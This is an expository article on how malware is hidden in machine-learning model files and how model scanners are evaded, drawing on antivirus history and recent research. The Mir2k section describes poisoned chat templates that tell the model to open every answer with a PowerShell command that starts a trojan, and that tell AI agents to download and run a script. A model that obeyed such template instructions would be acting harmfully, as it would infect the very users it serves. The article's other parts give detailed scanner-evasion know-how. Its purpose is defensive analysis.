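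They tested this on a 178-megabyte version of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. It could hold 26.8 megabytes of malware while losing at most 1% accuracy, or 36.9 megabytes if they retrained the remaining weights afterwards. Smaller models could hold less before their accuracy dropped. The accuracy of MobileNet, a 13.55-megabyte model, fell from 71.9% to 39.7% when they inserted 3.4 megabytes of malware, and to 0.1% with 7.1 megabytes.

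Wang and colleagues uploaded models with malware hidden in them to VirusTotal, and none of its 58 antivirus engines flagged them. When they had earlier uploaded eight of their malware samples without the models, at least half of the engines detected each one. Splitting the malware into groups of three bytes was enough to defeat the engines' signatures.

Models have room for hidden data because they store their weights more precisely than they need to. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports experiments in which overwriting the least significant bits of all the weights in a layer could hide large amounts of data. Models that use fewer bits per weight, as many GGUF files do, should have less room.

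Later methods are harder to detect or remove. *MEASER* (2025) describes one that spreads the payload over the larger weights of a language model. A statistical detector missed it, and randomizing the lowest bits of every weight could not remove it without badly damaging the model.

Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, hide data by reordering a model's weights without changing their values. In a simple network with two tables of weights, rearranging the rows of the first and the columns of the second in the same way leaves the network's output unchanged. A table with *n* different rows can be ordered in *n*! ways, so the choice of order can store log₂(*n*!) bits. That is 88 bits (11 bytes) for 26 rows and about 43,000 bits (5.4 kilobytes) for 4,096 rows. A large language model has many such tables.

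The same property provides a defence. Wood and Stringer rearranged all the weights of a language model at random, which destroyed the payloads of every existing method they tested and hardly affected the model's performance. Earlier versions of this defence had moved less than two thirds of the weights. A hub or user could apply it to any model without first detecting a payload. But it changes the file's hash, so users can no longer check the file against the hash of the original.

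Malware in the weights can't do anything on its own, because the loader treats it as numbers. Wang and colleagues assume that a separate program on the victim's computer extracts and runs it. Wood and Stringer assume that a small routine does this when the model is loaded, for example from a pickle. Such a routine might look harmless, since it mostly rearranges tensors, but it still has to run the code it recovers. Scanners are therefore more likely to find this routine than the payload. Wood and Stringer write that in real attacks the payload has usually been outside the weights.

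### The Mir2k trojan

In November 2026 an attacker used a different method, relying on the user to extract the hidden payload from a model file. Düzgün discovered the attack in two GGUF models from a new Hugging Face account called Mir2k. Both were advertised as "uncensored", meaning they would answer requests that the original models refuse. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models people were expecting.

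The attacker uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November. Each contained a Windows trojan that could steal passwords, record keystrokes, watch the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. The 11.47-megabyte trojan sat after the last tensor, in a part of the file that the loader never reads, so the models worked normally.

In the first file, the trojan was uncompressed but followed by about half a megabyte of filler. A scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes, as some early antivirus programs did, would have read only filler. In the second file, the attacker compressed the trojan with Deflate, the method used in most ZIP files, so signatures for the original program no longer matched.

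At first nothing in either file could start the trojan. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 26 November the attacker replaced both models' chat templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. If a user ran this command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the trojan.

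By 27 November the two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads. Nobody knows how many computers were infected. Some people will have downloaded a model more than once, many won't have run the command, and files from before 26 November contained the trojan but not the template that triggered it.

Antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the files. The pickle scanners had nothing to find, because a GGUF file contains no pickle. KIberblick points out that Hugging Face, according to its documentation, scans only files under 2 gigabytes for viruses. The first model has nine billion weights and would normally be larger than that, so the virus scan may have skipped it.

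A much simpler check, for data after the end of the weights, would have caught both files. The header and tensor table of a GGUF file show exactly where the weights end, so a scanner can report anything after that point without recognising the malware or decompressing it. Antivirus engines can't apply this check to ordinary programs, because many legitimate installers store their data after the end of the program itself. The safetensors loader already enforces a similar rule by refusing any file that its tensors don't fill exactly.

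The check would not catch a malicious chat template, which models in safetensors format can also have in a separate file. In the other three malicious repositories that Düzgün found, the model file contained no trojan, but their templates contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script from the internet.

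## Polymorphic code and interchangeable functions

Encrypted viruses kept the same decryption routine from copy to copy, which antivirus analysts could use as a signature. In 1990 virus writers began to vary the routine as well, producing what is called polymorphic code. *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007) identifies the first polymorphic family as Chameleon, by Mark Washburn. Washburn built one member of the family, 1260, from the published code of an older virus and gave it a decryption routine that changed at random in each copy. A fixed signature could not identify such a virus, and its appearance shook the antivirus industry.

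### Mutation engines

The part of a polymorphic virus that writes new decryption routines is called a mutation engine. It works because many different sequences of instructions can do the same job. Any decryption routine has to keep track of its position in the encrypted body, hold a key, change each byte and repeat until the body ends. The table describes two routines an engine might write. AX, BX, SI and DI are registers, small storage slots inside the processor.

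| One copy | Another copy |
|---|---|
| Put the start of the body in SI | Put the key in BX |
| Put the key in AX | Copy AX into itself |
| XOR the byte at SI with the key | Put the start of the body in DI |
| Move SI to the next byte | Subtract the key from the byte at DI |
| Repeat the last two steps until the body ends | Do nothing |
| | Move DI to the next byte |
| | Repeat the last three steps until the body ends |

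The routine on the right uses different registers, loads the key before the position, and subtracts where the other XORs. It also contains two junk instructions, which have no effect. An engine makes all these choices at random and encrypts the body of the new copy to match, for example by adding the key if the routine will subtract it.

A few small choices give a very large number of routines. If an engine can choose among three registers for the position, four for the key and three operations, it has 36 combinations. If it can also put one of ten junk instructions, or none, in each of five places, that multiplies the total by 11⁵, to about 5.8 million.

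In 1992 a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, which other people could attach to their own viruses to make them polymorphic. Several similar engines followed, and then kits that let people build whole viruses without understanding how polymorphic code worked. Beaucamps writes that with these kits, people began to mass-produce viruses by the thousand.

### Recognising a routine that changes

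Antivirus developers first tried to recognise the changing routine itself. They could put wildcards in a signature, which are positions where the scanner accepts any byte. According to Skulason, this worked only for viruses that varied very little, such as one that switched between two instructions differing by a single bit. A virus could defeat wildcards by inserting a random number of junk instructions, because the remaining bytes were then no longer at fixed distances from each other.

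Variable-length wildcards allow for such gaps, although some scanners were not designed to handle them. But the pattern still matches only if the necessary instructions are the same and come in the same order. An engine that changes the registers, the order or the encryption operation produces routines that no single pattern fits.

Developers could also use many signatures for one virus. Several vendors reliably detected Whale, a virus from 1990, with a fairly large set of simple signatures. The method fails when a routine has more variants than anyone can list. Skulason describes a company that could not detect a polymorphic virus in general but had obtained the samples that a product review was going to use. It seems to have added signatures for those samples alone. Its product scored 100% in the review, but a later examination found that it detected only 5% of the virus's copies. A model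 scanner that blocks the functions used in published attacks can get a misleadingly good score in a similar way, even if nobody intends it.

Dark Avenger's engine called for a different method, which used the limits of what the engine could write:

1. Assume that the file is infected.
2. Look at the first instruction that runs.
3. If the engine could not have written this instruction, the file is free of that engine's viruses, and the check ends.
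4. Otherwise, go to the next instruction and repeat step 3.
5. If the check reaches the end of the decryption loop, report an infection.

This works well if the engine uses few kinds of instruction. Suppose it can write 40% of the instructions that occur in ordinary programs, and that a harmless program's instructions are independent of each other. The chance that the engine could have written ten of them in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. If the engine can write 90% of them, the chance is 35%, and the scanner raises far too many false alarms. An engine that used every possible instruction would make the check useless. Virus writers could also disguise the end of the loop, so that the scanner couldn't detect where to stop.

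Statistical analysis, which counts how often certain instructions occur in the routine, was even more error-prone, and developers generally avoided it because of the false alarms. They did write detailed rules for individual viruses. Skulason gives the example of a rule that checks the file's length, the destination of its first jump, how many of its first ten instructions belong to a set of five, and the positions of two further instructions. Developers had to work out such a rule for each virus, and for some viruses no set of rules was accurate enough.

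All these methods had the same problems. Work on one polymorphic virus did not make the next one easier to detect. As engines produced more varied routines, more harmless programs happened to resemble one of them. A scanner that correctly detected an infection could still misidentify the virus, because different engines could produce similar routines. The scanner also could not repair the infected program, because the virus usually stored the program's missing bytes in its encrypted body.

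False alarms were a problem only for the defenders. A virus often tests whether a program is already infected, to avoid infecting it twice. If the test wrongly finds an infection, the virus skips that program and infects another. An antivirus product that made the same mistake would flag a harmless program as infected.

Some virus writers also tried to mislead analysts. A "slow" polymorphic virus changed its routine only from one computer or day to the next, so an analyst who infected a few test files on one computer might think one signature was enough. Other writers replaced obvious junk with ordinary-looking operations, such as checking the operating system version, because a long run of useless instructions is suspicious.

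The more lasting solution was to let the virus decrypt itself in an emulator and then search the decrypted body, which was the same in every copy even though the decryption routine varied.

### Metamorphic code

Metamorphic viruses removed this last constant part by rewriting their whole body in each copy. When Skulason wrote, viruses that replaced their own instructions with equivalent ones were still only theoretical. Beaucamps dates the first metamorphic techniques to 1997, when the virus Tiny Mutation Compiler carried a compiler and its own source code in encrypted form. When it ran, it decrypted the source, inserted useless code, rearranged the rest and compiled a new version of itself.

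Later viruses rewrote their machine code directly. Miss Lexotan, from 1998, took its instructions apart, replaced them with equivalents and added useless ones. A seemingly useless instruction can destroy a value the virus still needs, so Miss Lexotan contained special instructions with no effect, which recorded the registers in use at each point. Zmist, from 2000, scattered its decryption routine among the instructions of the infected program. MetaPHOR, from 2002, could infect both Windows and Linux programs. Encryption was optional for it because its unencrypted body was different each time, and it left the body unencrypted in about one of every 16 copies.

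These viruses were hard to write. Beaucamps found that few used the most advanced methods and that those that did were often buggy and easy to stop. Beaucamps still expected metamorphic code to make existing protection obsolete, partly because antivirus software can't monopolize the computer it protects. It has to check many files quickly, while a virus writer can make analysis as slow as possible. A model hub has more time, since it can spend minutes on each file.

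### One operation, many functions

Rewriting code this way does little against a scanner that checks a pickle's imports, because the pickle still has to name the function it calls. An attacker generally has to call a different function to change that name, so the equivalent of polymorphic code in model files is swapping one function for another.

Python offers many alternatives because its libraries are built in layers. Only a few basic functions run commands or execute text as code, and scanner developers know them well. But many library functions call these basic functions. An attacker who can control what such a library function passes on can do the same harm under a name that may not be on any blocklist. Liu and colleagues call a library function that can be used this way a gadget.

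Kellas and colleagues got two test pickles past ModelScan's blocklist. The first wrote to a file of the attacker's choice, using a standard Python library whose functions ModelScan did not block. The second called a function that ModelScan did block, but reached it through a different module. When a Python module imports something for its own use, other code can usually reach it through that module, so one function can have many names.

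ModelTracer, which runs a model and records its calls to the operating system, missed the pickle that wrote a file because it did not treat writing files as malicious. It detected the other pickle, because a function's name does not affect the system calls it causes, but only after the command had run.

Producing another decryption routine takes almost no work, because a mutation engine writes a new one for every copy. Finding a gadget takes more, because it must already exist in a library that the victim has. Once a scanner blocks a gadget, the attacker can't reuse it with a different payload. How long a blocklist can keep up therefore depends on how many gadgets there are and how quickly people find them.

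### The search for gadgets

Liu and colleagues searched Python's standard library and three popular packages, NumPy, SymPy and Pandas, because victims were likely to have them. The standard library comes with Python, and anyone who installs PyTorch also gets NumPy and SymPy.

The researchers looked for two kinds of gadget. An attack gadget does the harm, for example by running code or reading a file. Many attack gadgets belong to a class, so a pickle has to look them up inside it. Scanners flag direct use of `getattr` for this lookup, so a helper gadget replaces it.

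The search had five stages:

1. Split each library's source code into individual functions.
2. In each function, trace how data moves from one variable to another through assignments, loops and calls.
3. Keep the function if data from its caller can reach a known dangerous operation.
4. Give the code and the traced path to a language model, which writes a test exploit. Run the test, return any error message to the model and let it try again.
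5. Replace any open use of `getattr` with a helper gadget.

A simple search for functions that contain a dangerous operation found about 1,800 candidates, and tracing the data reduced them to 447. Liu and colleagues checked 150 of these by hand and found that data from the caller could reach the dangerous operation in every one. They also checked 150 of the discarded functions, and eight were potentially exploitable. If the same proportion holds for all the discarded functions, the tool missed about 70 possible gadgets.

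The language model produced 108 exploits that passed the automatic test, and 104 of them were valid on inspection. Liu and colleagues found another 29 gadgets by hand, 16 among the model's failed attempts and 13 by considering dangerous operations that the tool had not covered. This brought the total to 133, including four helpers. About half of the 133 could run any code the attacker chose, and most of the others could read or write files. More than half came from the standard library, so they are available on almost any computer with Python.

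The model, DeepSeek-V3, thus found over three quarters of the gadgets, doing work that would otherwise need an expert. A small trial with GPT-4o gave similar results, and newer models have since overtaken DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues don't report the cost of the search or compare it with a manual one, so the saving is hard to estimate. Defenders could use the same method to search each new version of a library and block the gadgets they find, perhaps before an attacker uses them.

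Liu and colleagues then put each gadget in an ordinary pickle and tested four scanners: ModelScan, PickleScan, the version of PickleScan that Hugging Face runs, and Protect AI's online scanner. All or nearly all the gadgets evaded the first three. Protect AI's scanner did best, catching about 15 gadgets and missing the other 89%.

Liu and colleagues were looking for functions that the scanners did not block, so these high evasion rates are partly a result of the search and don't measure how often a typical attack would succeed. The number of gadgets is better evidence against blocklists, because it shows how many dangerous functions the lists missed in a small part of the Python code in use.

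The result for Hugging Face also depends on what counts as detection. Liu and colleagues counted a warning about an unfamiliar import as a failure to detect the gadget. That seems reasonable, because harmless models often trigger such warnings, and users who keep seeing them are likely to stop reading them. Many gadgets also have names that would not worry even a careful user.

### Patching the lists

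Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the developers. Protect AI improved its online scanner, and the researchers' rewards had reached $12,000 by the time they presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

In results published in July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues tested the latest open-source scanners on 57 of the gadget files. PickleScan detected seven and ModelScan none. Fickling detected all 57, but it also flags nearly every harmless model, so this is weak evidence that it can recognise gadgets. PyTorch's weights-only mode refused all 57 because it blocks any function not on its allowlist, whether or not the function is known to be dangerous. The test did not include the commercial scanner that Protect AI had improved, so other scanners' lists may cover more of the gadgets.

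More gaps in PickleScan's blocklist emerged in 2026. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 456* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, describes a function in Python's standard library that fetches another function when given its name as text. PickleScan did not block this function, so an attacker could use it to call anything on the blocklist. The pickle would contain the forbidden name only as text, where the scanner did not look for it.

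OSV's entry recommends blocking the function but warns that attackers could find others that do the same. It also suggests checking the text that a pickle passes to functions. This would catch simple cases, but it has the same weakness as searching for byte signatures.

The security company Corgea carries another advisory, which lists several standard library modules that can run commands and that no version of PickleScan had blocked. The tests used version 1.0.3, the latest in February 2026. Averlon's copy, *PickleScan has multiple stdlib modules with direct RCE not in blocklist*, calls the blocklist approach "fundamentally flawed" because people can discover new dangerous functions quickly.

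Blocking a gadget probably causes few false alarms, since few harmless models need an obscure function that happens to run commands. In this respect gadgets are easier to block than polymorphic viruses, whose routines came to resemble ordinary code. Blocking every gadget is difficult, however, because each library update can add more and victims have many libraries that Liu and colleagues did not search.

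### Why no detector is perfect

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved by contradiction that no program can detect every virus without error:

1. Suppose that a program D can examine any program and always correctly report whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program C that contains D and starts by running D on C itself.
3. If D reports that C is a virus, C stops. It never infects anything, so D was wrong.
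4. If D reports that C is not a virus, C infects another program. It is a virus after all, so D was wrong again.

D is wrong in either case, so a perfect detector can't exist.

A similar argument applies to metamorphic code. If a program could always determine whether two versions of a virus do the same thing, a virus writer could create two versions that each run this program on the pair. If it reports that they are equivalent, one version prints a 1 and the other a 0. If it reports that they are different, neither prints anything. The report is wrong in both cases, so no program can recognise every rewritten copy of a virus by comparing it with the original.

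*An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) showed that some viruses cannot be detected by any program, even under a looser definition of detection. Cohen had still believed that any one virus could be detected by a method designed for it. As Spinellis summarises the result, some viruses can evolve to contain the detection program. Whichever detector someone builds, one of such a virus's possible descendants can run it and do the opposite of what the detector predicts. Chess and White thought this would make little immediate difference to real antivirus products.

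Real scanners usually have an easier task, because they look for known viruses of limited size. If the virus never changes, the search is quick, taking no more than *N* + *M* steps to check a program of *N* bytes for a signature of *M* bytes. Spinellis proved that if the virus mutates, identifying it reliably is NP-complete. General methods for solving NP-complete problems can take exponentially longer as the problem grows, and a fast method for any one of these problems would provide a fast method for all of them.

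The proof uses satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Spinellis designed a virus that tries one combination of values in each generation. It carries a counter, which determines the combination, and a record of whether any combination has worked so far.

Spinellis's example is the formula "(*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀". It has two variables, so there are four settings to try.

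| Counter | *x*₀ | *x*₁ | Formula | Record passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

After four generations the counter is 4 and the record is "true". Suppose a detector must decide whether a program with these two values is a descendant of the original virus. The correct answer is yes only if some setting satisfies the formula, so a fast and perfectly reliable detector would solve satisfiability quickly. Running the virus to find out would be slow, because a formula with 30 variables has more than a billion settings.

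### What the proofs leave open

The proofs apply to detectors that never make a mistake. In Cohen's argument, if D reports that C is a virus, the report is wrong only because C then does nothing. Few people would mind a false alarm about a program that contains a complete infection routine. Cohen recognised that defenders might accept some false alarms, and even some misses, to catch most viruses.

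Spinellis makes the same point about the satisfiability virus. A scanner could report every program with the virus's general structure, regardless of its counter and record. It would sometimes report a program that could not have descended from the original, but hardly any harmless program has that structure. The scanner runs in time proportional to the program's length, so the NP-completeness result is no obstacle to it.

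A virus that changes a great deal leaves a scanner only short patterns to search for, and short patterns also turn up by chance in harmless files. Spinellis estimates that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files is likely to contain any given sequence of four bytes. A model file of that size probably would too, because most of its bytes are nearly random weights. Short signatures would therefore be practical only if the scanner searched only the pickle.

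The proofs also assume that programs can do anything a computer can do. Cohen pointed out that a system that can only display files can't spread a virus, whatever the files contain. A language can do much more than display files and still be too limited for the proofs to apply.

Pickle's own opcodes form such a language. They include no loops or conditional branches, so the loader runs each one at most once, in order, until it reaches STOP. Cohen's program C must choose between two actions based on D's report, and pickle opcodes alone can't express that choice. A scanner can follow a pickle to the end in a limited number of steps and, in principle, list everything the pickle imports.

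The list is exact only if the scanner can work out every name without running the imported functions. Qin and colleagues found a case where it can't. Three opcodes import a function by number, which the loader looks up in a table that Python keeps in memory. A pickle can alter this table before using it, so the number may no longer refer to the function the scanner expects.

Qin and colleagues built two test files that did this. ModelScan read both and found nothing wrong. PickleScan flagged them because they imported an unfamiliar module, but it did not identify the dangerous function. A bug prevented Fickling from reading them. Defenders can close this gap by tracking changes to the table or by refusing files that use these opcodes. Kellas and colleagues removed support for these opcodes from their own loader.

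Knowing which functions a file imports does not show what those functions do. They are written in Python or other languages with loops and conditions, so Cohen's result applies to them. No method can decide correctly, for every possible library function, whether an attacker could misuse it. A blocklist depends on people identifying each dangerous function before an attacker does. An allowlist avoids most of the problem because it refuses any function that nobody has approved, although someone still has to judge the approved ones correctly.

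A scanner can also examine how a pickle uses a function. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows the opcodes without running any imported function outside PyTorch's allowlist. It records what the pickle would pass to each of those functions, removes the routine steps and has a language model judge the rest. For one malicious model, this reduced 258 steps to two. In three runs on 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, DITTO missed no malicious file and flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones. It could accept the harmless image-recognition models that other scanners had flagged for using `getattr`. But the 92 malicious files did not include the gadget files from Liu and colleagues' study, so the test doesn't show how well the language model would recognise a harmful function with a harmless-looking name.

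## When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

Every detection method described so far works only if the scanner examines the same instructions that the computer will run. To find those instructions, the scanner has to work out the file's type and then parse the file into its parts. If the loader does either step differently, the scanner may examine the wrong bytes or none at all. An attacker can then reuse old, well-known malware by changing only the file structure around it.

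### Disguised file types

Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, tested antivirus products for this flaw. They took five simple viruses, including a harmless test file that all antivirus products detect, and altered the files that contained them. They submitted the files to VirusTotal, where 36 scanners were available throughout the study. An attack succeeded if a scanner recognised the original file but missed the altered one, and the intended application could still open the altered file. They found 45 successful attacks. In 21, the scanner mistook the file's type, and in 24 it misread the file's structure. Every scanner was vulnerable to both kinds.

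Most file formats have a characteristic sequence of bytes at a fixed position. ClamAV identified a file's format by comparing its first 1,024 bytes with a list of these sequences and stopping at the first match. But a file can contain the sequences of two formats if they belong in different positions, so an attacker can disguise a file by adding the sequence of another format. The disguise works if the scanner finds the false sequence first and the application that opens the file ignores it. In ClamAV, this was possible with 12 pairs of formats.

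One attack used tar, an archive format. A tar archive begins with the name of the first file inside it, so Jana and Shmatikov chose a name that ClamAV identified as the start of a chat program's settings file. ClamAV therefore didn't unpack the archive. It searched the bytes, but it looked for the test virus only at the start of the file, and the virus was in the middle. In another attack, ClamAV identified an archive as an MPEG video and skipped it, because no major virus infected videos.

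Putting a virus in an unusual archive format also worked well. Even the best scanner could not unpack five of the 11 formats. Changing the file's extension did not work, because all the scanners checked the contents instead.

### Misread archives

The other 24 attacks changed the headers, the parts of a file that describe the rest. In a tar archive, each file has a header that gives its length, which a program uses to find the next header. Jana and Shmatikov put a clean file before an infected one in an archive, then changed the length in the clean file's header so that it pointed into the middle of the next header. Of the 36 scanners, 35 missed the virus. The ordinary tar program detected that the altered header did not match its checksum, a number computed from the contents to reveal errors, so it skipped that header, searched for the next one and extracted the infected file.

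Most of the scanners ignored checksums, and here that caused them to miss a virus. This happened even though ignoring checksums seems the safer choice, since a damaged archive can contain a virus too.

| Change to the file | Scanners that missed the virus (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Tar archive: a length that points into the next header | 35 |
| Tar archive: a length greater than the whole archive | 29 |
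| Gzip file: the virus split between two compressed streams | 20 |
| Tar archive with an infected ZIP archive after it | 20 |
| ZIP archive: random bytes at the start | 12 |
| Linux program: a header that gives the wrong byte order | 12 |
| Gzip file: random bytes at the end | 8 |

They found many of the errors automatically, using this procedure:

1. Take a clean file and an infected file in the same format.
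2. Change one field in the clean file's header.
3. Check whether the ordinary application still opens the clean file. If it doesn't, try another field.
4. Make the same change to the infected file and submit it to VirusTotal.
5. If a scanner no longer detects the virus, its parser differs from the application's.

This found dozens of errors in 21 scanners, without access to their source code.

### Which repairs could work

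Jana and Shmatikov thought it was close to hopeless to fix this with a better parser when the scanner runs on a mail server or in the cloud. The scanner would have to read each file as every application on every protected computer does, bugs included, and its developers would have to update it whenever any of those applications changed. It also couldn't just reject files that break the rules of their format, because legitimate software often produces them. Jana and Shmatikov cite an estimate that up to 68% of Windows programs in circulation have structural anomalies.

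They saw problems with most other repairs too. A scanner could examine a file as every type it might be, but attackers could slow it down with files that match many types. Using several scanners helps if each attack fools only some of them, but an attacker can combine several changes in one file. Opening the file in a virtual copy of the user's computer works only if the copy has the same applications in the same versions. The copy would also have to imitate the user, since some archiving programs offer to repair a damaged file and most people accept.

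Scanning on the user's computer, after an application had parsed the file, was more promising. Antivirus software already did this with archives by scanning the extracted files when the user opened them. For a Word document, the application would have to pass the parsed contents to the scanner. The scanner and the application could also share a parser. ClamAV resisted both gzip attacks in the table because its gzip library had similar origins to the gzip program.

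### Later attacks on antivirus scanners

Parsers still read some files differently. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 ZIP parsers in 19 programming languages and found such differences between almost every pair. The ZIP specification is imprecise, so programmers have interpreted it differently. The researchers used these differences to get past secure email gateways, among other things.

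In March 2026 a researcher published a method called Zombie ZIP. The archive's header labels the contents as uncompressed when they are compressed, so a scanner searches the compressed bytes and finds no signatures. Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026) reports that about 60 of 63 antivirus engines missed malware hidden this way.

The danger is much smaller than this number suggests, because ordinary archive programs can't extract the contents either. The attacker needs a special program on the victim's computer to recover the payload, as with malware hidden in a model's weights. Antivirus software can still detect that program, or known malware once it is unpacked. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes warnings about software flaws, first believed that ordinary tools could open the file. It later reclassified the method as obfuscation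 in its *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026).

A scanner can also recognise a Zombie ZIP without decompressing it, by comparing the compressed and uncompressed sizes given in the header. Stevens (2026), in *Analyzing "Zombie Zip" Files (CVE-2026-0866)*, notes that these should be equal if the contents are uncompressed. In the sample, they were 70 and 68 bytes respectively.

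Gmail now uses a neural network called Magika to identify file types and help decide which specialised scanner should examine an attachment. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied a version that read only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file. Google had published the same network that Gmail was using, so the researchers could calculate which bytes most affected its output, try replacements and keep the most effective ones. They changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments. With 13 bytes changed, Magika misidentified 90% of files in seven common formats.

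They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. To make this easier, they chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect and removed its extension, because with the extension Gmail seemed to send the file to its PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. Google has since deployed a more robust version of Magika that differs from the public one. Against this version, even a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20% of the time.

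### Models that load but don't scan

Similar attacks on model files can be more dangerous than Zombie ZIP because the victim's normal loader may open the file and run the payload.

PickleScan used Python's standard ZIP library to open PyTorch's ZIP archives, but PyTorch has its own, more tolerant ZIP reader. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1945* describes how an attacker could change certain flags in the archive so that Python's library reported an error and PickleScan stopped, while PyTorch ignored the flags and loaded the model. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes two related flaws. PickleScan crashed if a file's name in its header differed from its name in the archive's directory, and it overlooked pickles with unusual extensions. PyTorch loaded the files in both cases. PickleScan's maintainer fixed these flaws in version 0.0.23.

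Sonatype had recommended that PickleScan use a more relaxed ZIP parser. MITRE's *PickleScan Security Bypass via Bad CRC in ZIP Archive* (2025) shows that version 0.0.29 did so but had another flaw of the same kind. PickleScan stopped at a file with a wrong checksum, whereas PyTorch's standard builds don't verify checksums. As with antivirus scanners, fixing one difference between two parsers left others in place.

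JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes this flaw and another in how PickleScan identified file types. If an ordinary pickle had an extension normally used for PyTorch files, PickleScan tried to read it as a PyTorch archive, failed and missed any malicious code in it. PyTorch identified the file by its contents and loaded the pickle. The antivirus scanners of 2012 had already stopped relying on extensions. PickleScan 0.0.31 fixed both flaws in September 2025, about two months after JFrog reported them.

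Attackers have used such differences outside the laboratory, though perhaps only to test them. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, each containing a reverse shell, that the hub had not marked as unsafe. The models were in 7z archives instead of the usual ZIP, which is probably why PickleScan didn't flag them. But PyTorch's normal loading function can't open a 7z archive either, so the victim would have had to unpack the file first.

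The pickle inside was also broken, which exposed a more serious weakness. PickleScan checked that the whole pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas the loader would run the reverse shell at the beginning before it reached the broken part and reported an error.

ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle that wrote a text file. PickleScan flagged the valid version. ReversingLabs then added one faulty instruction near the end. PickleScan reported an error but no dangerous function, and loading the pickle still wrote the file. Hugging Face removed the two malicious models within a day of the report and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken pickles.

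### Loading paths and scanner errors

In their gadget study, Liu and colleagues also searched systematically for such differences. They traced which public loading functions in machine-learning libraries eventually passed data to Python's pickle loader, then read the code to see what each library did to the file on the way. They found 22 loading paths in five libraries: NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo.

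The simplest loading path reads a plain pickle. Others go through several layers, such as a NeMo archive that contains a compressed Joblib file, which contains a pickle. Some paths exist only so that old files still work. For example, PyTorch no longer saves models as tar archives, but it still loads them.

To test the paths, Liu and colleagues used a well-known dangerous function that every scanner could recognise in a plain pickle. All four scanners missed it on 19 of the 22 paths. The best scanner, from Protect AI, at least partly handled the other three paths.

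They also looked for errors that would stop a scanner but not the real loader. They located the places where PickleScan, ModelScan or Python's ZIP library stops with an error, built files to trigger those errors, and checked whether the loader still accepted the files. They found nine such errors, seven of which let a malicious file pass all four scanners. Six of the nine were in the ZIP library. Another came from a mistake that PickleScan and ModelScan shared in looking up the two parts of an import's name.

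Library developers could remove some of the loading paths, but they don't always do so. Keras closed one path in version 3.9.0. The developers of TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models on servers, said a similar path was an intentional feature. NVIDIA closed one path in NeMo but put off closing another for a year because doing so would have made NeMo unusable.

Scanner developers have been slow to support these loading paths. When Qin and colleagues tested samples of them for a study published in October 2026, ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not scan any of the samples.

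### Reading files as the loader does

The antivirus precedent applies here because a model scanner with its own parser can interpret a file differently from the loader, just as an antivirus scanner can interpret one differently from the application that opens it. The problem should be easier to fix in model scanners, because their developers need to imitate a few libraries, most of them open source, while a mail server's antivirus scanner had to allow for any application its users might have.

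Qin and colleagues took this approach with DITTO, which finds the pickles in a file the same way each library does. It scanned every file in their test, including the loading-path samples.

DITTO needs continual maintenance because its developers have to follow changes in every library it covers, and two versions of a library may read the same file differently. The scanner also has to check every path a user might take, because the hub doesn't control which library or version someone uses to load the file. Calling the real loading function would avoid some of this work, but it could run the payload, so developers can safely reuse only the parts that unpack the file.

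### Refusing files that fail to scan

A simpler rule is to refuse any file that a scanner can't finish reading. JFrog recommends that companies remove every model whose scan fails. If the scanner reports the failure, this rule would block files that trigger any of the nine scanner errors Liu and colleagues found, and nobody would have to understand each flaw first.

For *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) built 145 groups of artificial test files, of which 70 were malicious, 65 harmless and 10 damaged. ModelScan failed to reach a verdict on 78 of the groups and made no mistakes on the rest.

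| Files | Flagged | Passed | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 malicious groups | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| 65 harmless groups | 0 | 45 | 20 |
| 10 damaged groups | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If a company accepted everything that ModelScan didn't flag, it would let in 48 of the 70 malicious groups. If it refused everything without a verdict, it would let in none, but would also reject 20 of the 65 harmless groups, or 31%. In this test, sending the files without a verdict to a second scanner, ModelAudit, would have the same result as refusing them, because ModelAudit flagged all 48 malicious groups and all 20 harmless ones.

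The 685 harmless files without a Hugging Face verdict are better evidence than artificial files, which can't show how many real models a company would lose by refusing files its scanner can't read. The 685 may be unusually hard to scan, though. Qin and colleagues found that ModelScan could read 69.5% of them and PickleScan 98.4%. Refusing the rest would exclude about 209 files with ModelScan but only 11 with PickleScan.

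The same 685 files were about 7% of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in popular recent repositories. One of them had 2.6 million downloads a month. If Hugging Face blocked files until they had a verdict, it would disrupt many users, at least until it improved its scanners.

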